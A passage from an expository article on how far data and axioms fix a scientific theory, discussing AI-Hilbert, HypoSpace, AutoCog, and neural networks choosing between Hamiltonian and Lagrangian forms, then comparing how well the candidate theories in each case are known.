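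The main test with missing axioms uses Kepler's third law, which relates the time two bodies take to orbit each other to their masses and distances. The researchers generated exact data from the law and counted how many points AI-Hilbert needed to recover it. It needed 46 points when only the axiom that defines the centre of mass was missing, and 71 when all five axioms were missing.

The change at these thresholds was abrupt. Below them, AI-Hilbert found formulas that fitted the data almost perfectly but weren't Kepler's law. Someone who didn't already know the law therefore couldn't have told from a good fit to 40 points that the formula was wrong and more data were needed. With noisy measurements, the thresholds would probably be higher.

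Cory-Wright and colleagues compare an axiom to infinitely many observations that count against every law outside a certain set but don't help to choose among the laws inside it. If the axioms leave several laws, choosing between them requires data or some preference, such as for simplicity.

If the axioms are complete, AI-Hilbert needs no data. It used three equations to derive the formula for the power that two orbiting bodies lose through gravitational waves. Setting up the problem took about four hours, and solving it took less than seven seconds. The formula follows from the axioms with certainty, but it could be wrong if an axiom is wrong.

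A wrong axiom is more dangerous than a missing one. If it contradicts the others, the system can prove anything, so every law appears to follow from the theory. AI-Hilbert avoids this by limiting how many axioms a proof may use and using the data to choose among them.

In one test, the researchers added a false version of Kepler's law that ignores the mass of the smaller body. For a planet with a thousandth of its star's mass, the predicted period is only 0.05% too long, so measurements of planets would hardly reveal the error. For two stars of equal mass, the predicted period is 41% too long. The researchers gave AI-Hilbert observations of pairs of stars and let it use at most five of the six axioms, and it recovered the correct law.

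That limit gave the system some help by setting the number of axioms to leave out. In a similar test with Einstein's formula for moving clocks, the researchers also required the system to reject one of two named axioms. Scientists facing Duhem's problem don't usually know how many of their assumptions are wrong or which ones to suspect.

### AI systems that propose theories

AI-Hilbert searches a space of formulas that its user defines. Language models can propose theories more freely, so it is harder to know which rival theories they have missed.

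*HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses problems small enough to list every valid answer. In one task, a model is given data on which parts of a system change when an experimenter disturbs each part, and proposes diagrams of what causes what. If A affects B and B affects C, disturbing A changes C whether or not there is also a direct link from A to C. Both diagrams fit the data, and an experimenter could tell them apart by disturbing A while holding B fixed. A chain of six parts has ten such optional links, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 diagrams fit.

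When 160 diagrams fitted the observations, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 was valid, but the models found only 58% to 72% of the diagrams in 160 attempts. In a task about combining genetic traits, none of seven models found any of the more complex valid explanations unless the researchers asked for a specific level of complexity. Newer models may do better, but checking each proposal would still not reveal that others are missing.

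The same study used real data on six yeast genes. Each experiment removed one or two genes and tested whether the cell survived, and each result ruled out some explanations of how the genes interact. The finding that cells died only when both genes in one pair were missing ruled out far more explanations than the other measurements. How much an experiment ruled out therefore depended on which rival explanations predicted different results for it.

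*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that looks for such experiments. AutoCog keeps two theories of how people make decisions, each written as a program. Language models design an experiment for which the theories predict different results, run it online with human participants, and replace or revise the theory that predicts worse. In the experiments, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from experts of differing reliability.

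In the first run, this procedure separated the final pair of theories clearly, with average squared errors of 0.0097 and 0.0482. In the second, where ratings could take more than two values, both of the final theories had an error of 0.0180:

- according to the diminishing-returns theory, raising a rating from 0 to 1 matters more than raising it from 4 to 5;
- according to the threshold theory, people treat a rating as good if it reaches a certain level and as bad otherwise.

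The researchers preferred the diminishing-returns theory because it predicted a nearly even split on only 20% of the choices, compared with 54% for the threshold theory. They then registered its predictions in advance and tested them on new participants. Where it disagreed with one of three older theories, the participants' choices matched its predictions more often. This comparison did not include the threshold theory.

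Two further predictions held. When one product had a one-point advantage among low ratings and the other had a one-point advantage among high ratings, people chose the first 58% of the time. Moving all the ratings up the scale weakened preferences by 2.9 percentage points, though the 95% confidence interval just included zero.

These results count against theories in which every point matters equally, but not clearly against the threshold theory. If many people consider a rating of 1 good enough, the step from 0 to 1 matters to them and the step from 4 to 5 doesn't. Looking at individuals would be a sharper test, because a person with one fixed threshold should respond to only one step on the scale, while a person with diminishing returns should respond to every step, but less strongly to each higher one.

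AutoCog's trials on simulated people point to the same difficulty. When the simulated choices contained no noise, the better of its two theories predicted behaviour almost perfectly. But when a language model compared the mechanisms in AutoCog's theories with the true ones, it rated their similarity at only 0.70 out of 1 on average. This average includes the weaker theories and depends on the language model's judgement, but it suggests that AutoCog can predict behaviour accurately with the wrong mechanism.

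Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, studied rival theories whose possible terms they had all listed in advance. They trained neural networks from many random starting points to predict the motion of simple physical systems. Each network combined up to 172 of these terms into an equation of motion. Physicists can derive such equations from the sum of kinetic and potential energy (Hamiltonian mechanics) or from the difference between them (Lagrangian mechanics).

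When trained on a weight on a spring or a simple pendulum, more than 90% of the networks learned something close to the Hamiltonian form. Most switched to the Lagrangian form after training on further systems, such as a planet's orbit. In one network, the number of important terms for the spring fell from 20 to 6 as the network learned three more systems.

The researchers also measured how closely each form matched what the networks had learned, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a spring moving near the speed of light, the two forms scored 0.9999 and 0.9995, so this system barely distinguished them. For a double pendulum, the scores were 0.97 for the Lagrangian and 0.73 for the Hamiltonian.

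The networks converged on the Lagrangian form partly because the data consisted of positions and velocities, which suit that form, while the Hamiltonian form needs momenta. With the right variables for each, the two forms predict the same motions, so the networks' agreement doesn't show that the Lagrangian form describes nature better.

Language models may also have an advantage over human scientists when evidence does exclude a theory. *Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) compared the two groups' theories about public discussion of race and gender inequality. The models' theories predicted the data better on two of four tasks, and the models were quicker to abandon a theory when new data arrived. Abandoning a theory quickly helps when it is wrong, but it doesn't show how many other theories would fit the new data equally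 well.

### Which theories count as candidates

The cases differ in how well anyone can say which theories were in the running.

| Case | Candidates | What remains | What could lie outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, from early growth | infection and recovery rates in the standard model | almost any final share | a delay before people become infectious |
| Ising model | theories with the stated symmetry and two adjustable quantities | values within a millionth of each other | a critical state without that symmetry |
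| Seven-particle amplitude, three loops | combinations of words in 42 letters | one symbol | a formula that needs another letter |
| Kepler's law, from 71 exact points | polynomials up to degree 4 | one law | a law that isn't a polynomial |
| AutoCog's second run | any theory the language models might write | at least two theories | unknown |

In the first four rows, the candidates have an exact description, so other people can repeat the calculation and check how much freedom remains. AutoCog's user also sets some limits, such as the inputs and outputs of each theory, but nobody has a list of the programs that fit within them. The search happened to end with two theories that fitted equally well, which gives a minimum for the remaining freedom but no maximum, as with earlier searches over incomplete lists.

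A precise estimate of a law is reliable only if the correct law is among the candidates considered. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall tried to explain Mercury's orbit by changing the exponent in Newton's law, so that gravity would weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Among laws of this form, Mercury's orbit determined the exponent to about eight decimal places. But later calculations of the Moon's orbit ruled out Hall's value, and general relativity, which explained Mercury's orbit, isn't a law of this form.

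The conformal bootstrap is less exposed to this problem because it excludes values of Δσ and Δε for every theory that meets its assumptions, including theories nobody has thought of. A rival theory with different values would have to break one of those assumptions, and physicists can test them separately. By contrast, Hall varied one number in a known formula, and AutoCog considers theories one at a time as language models write them.
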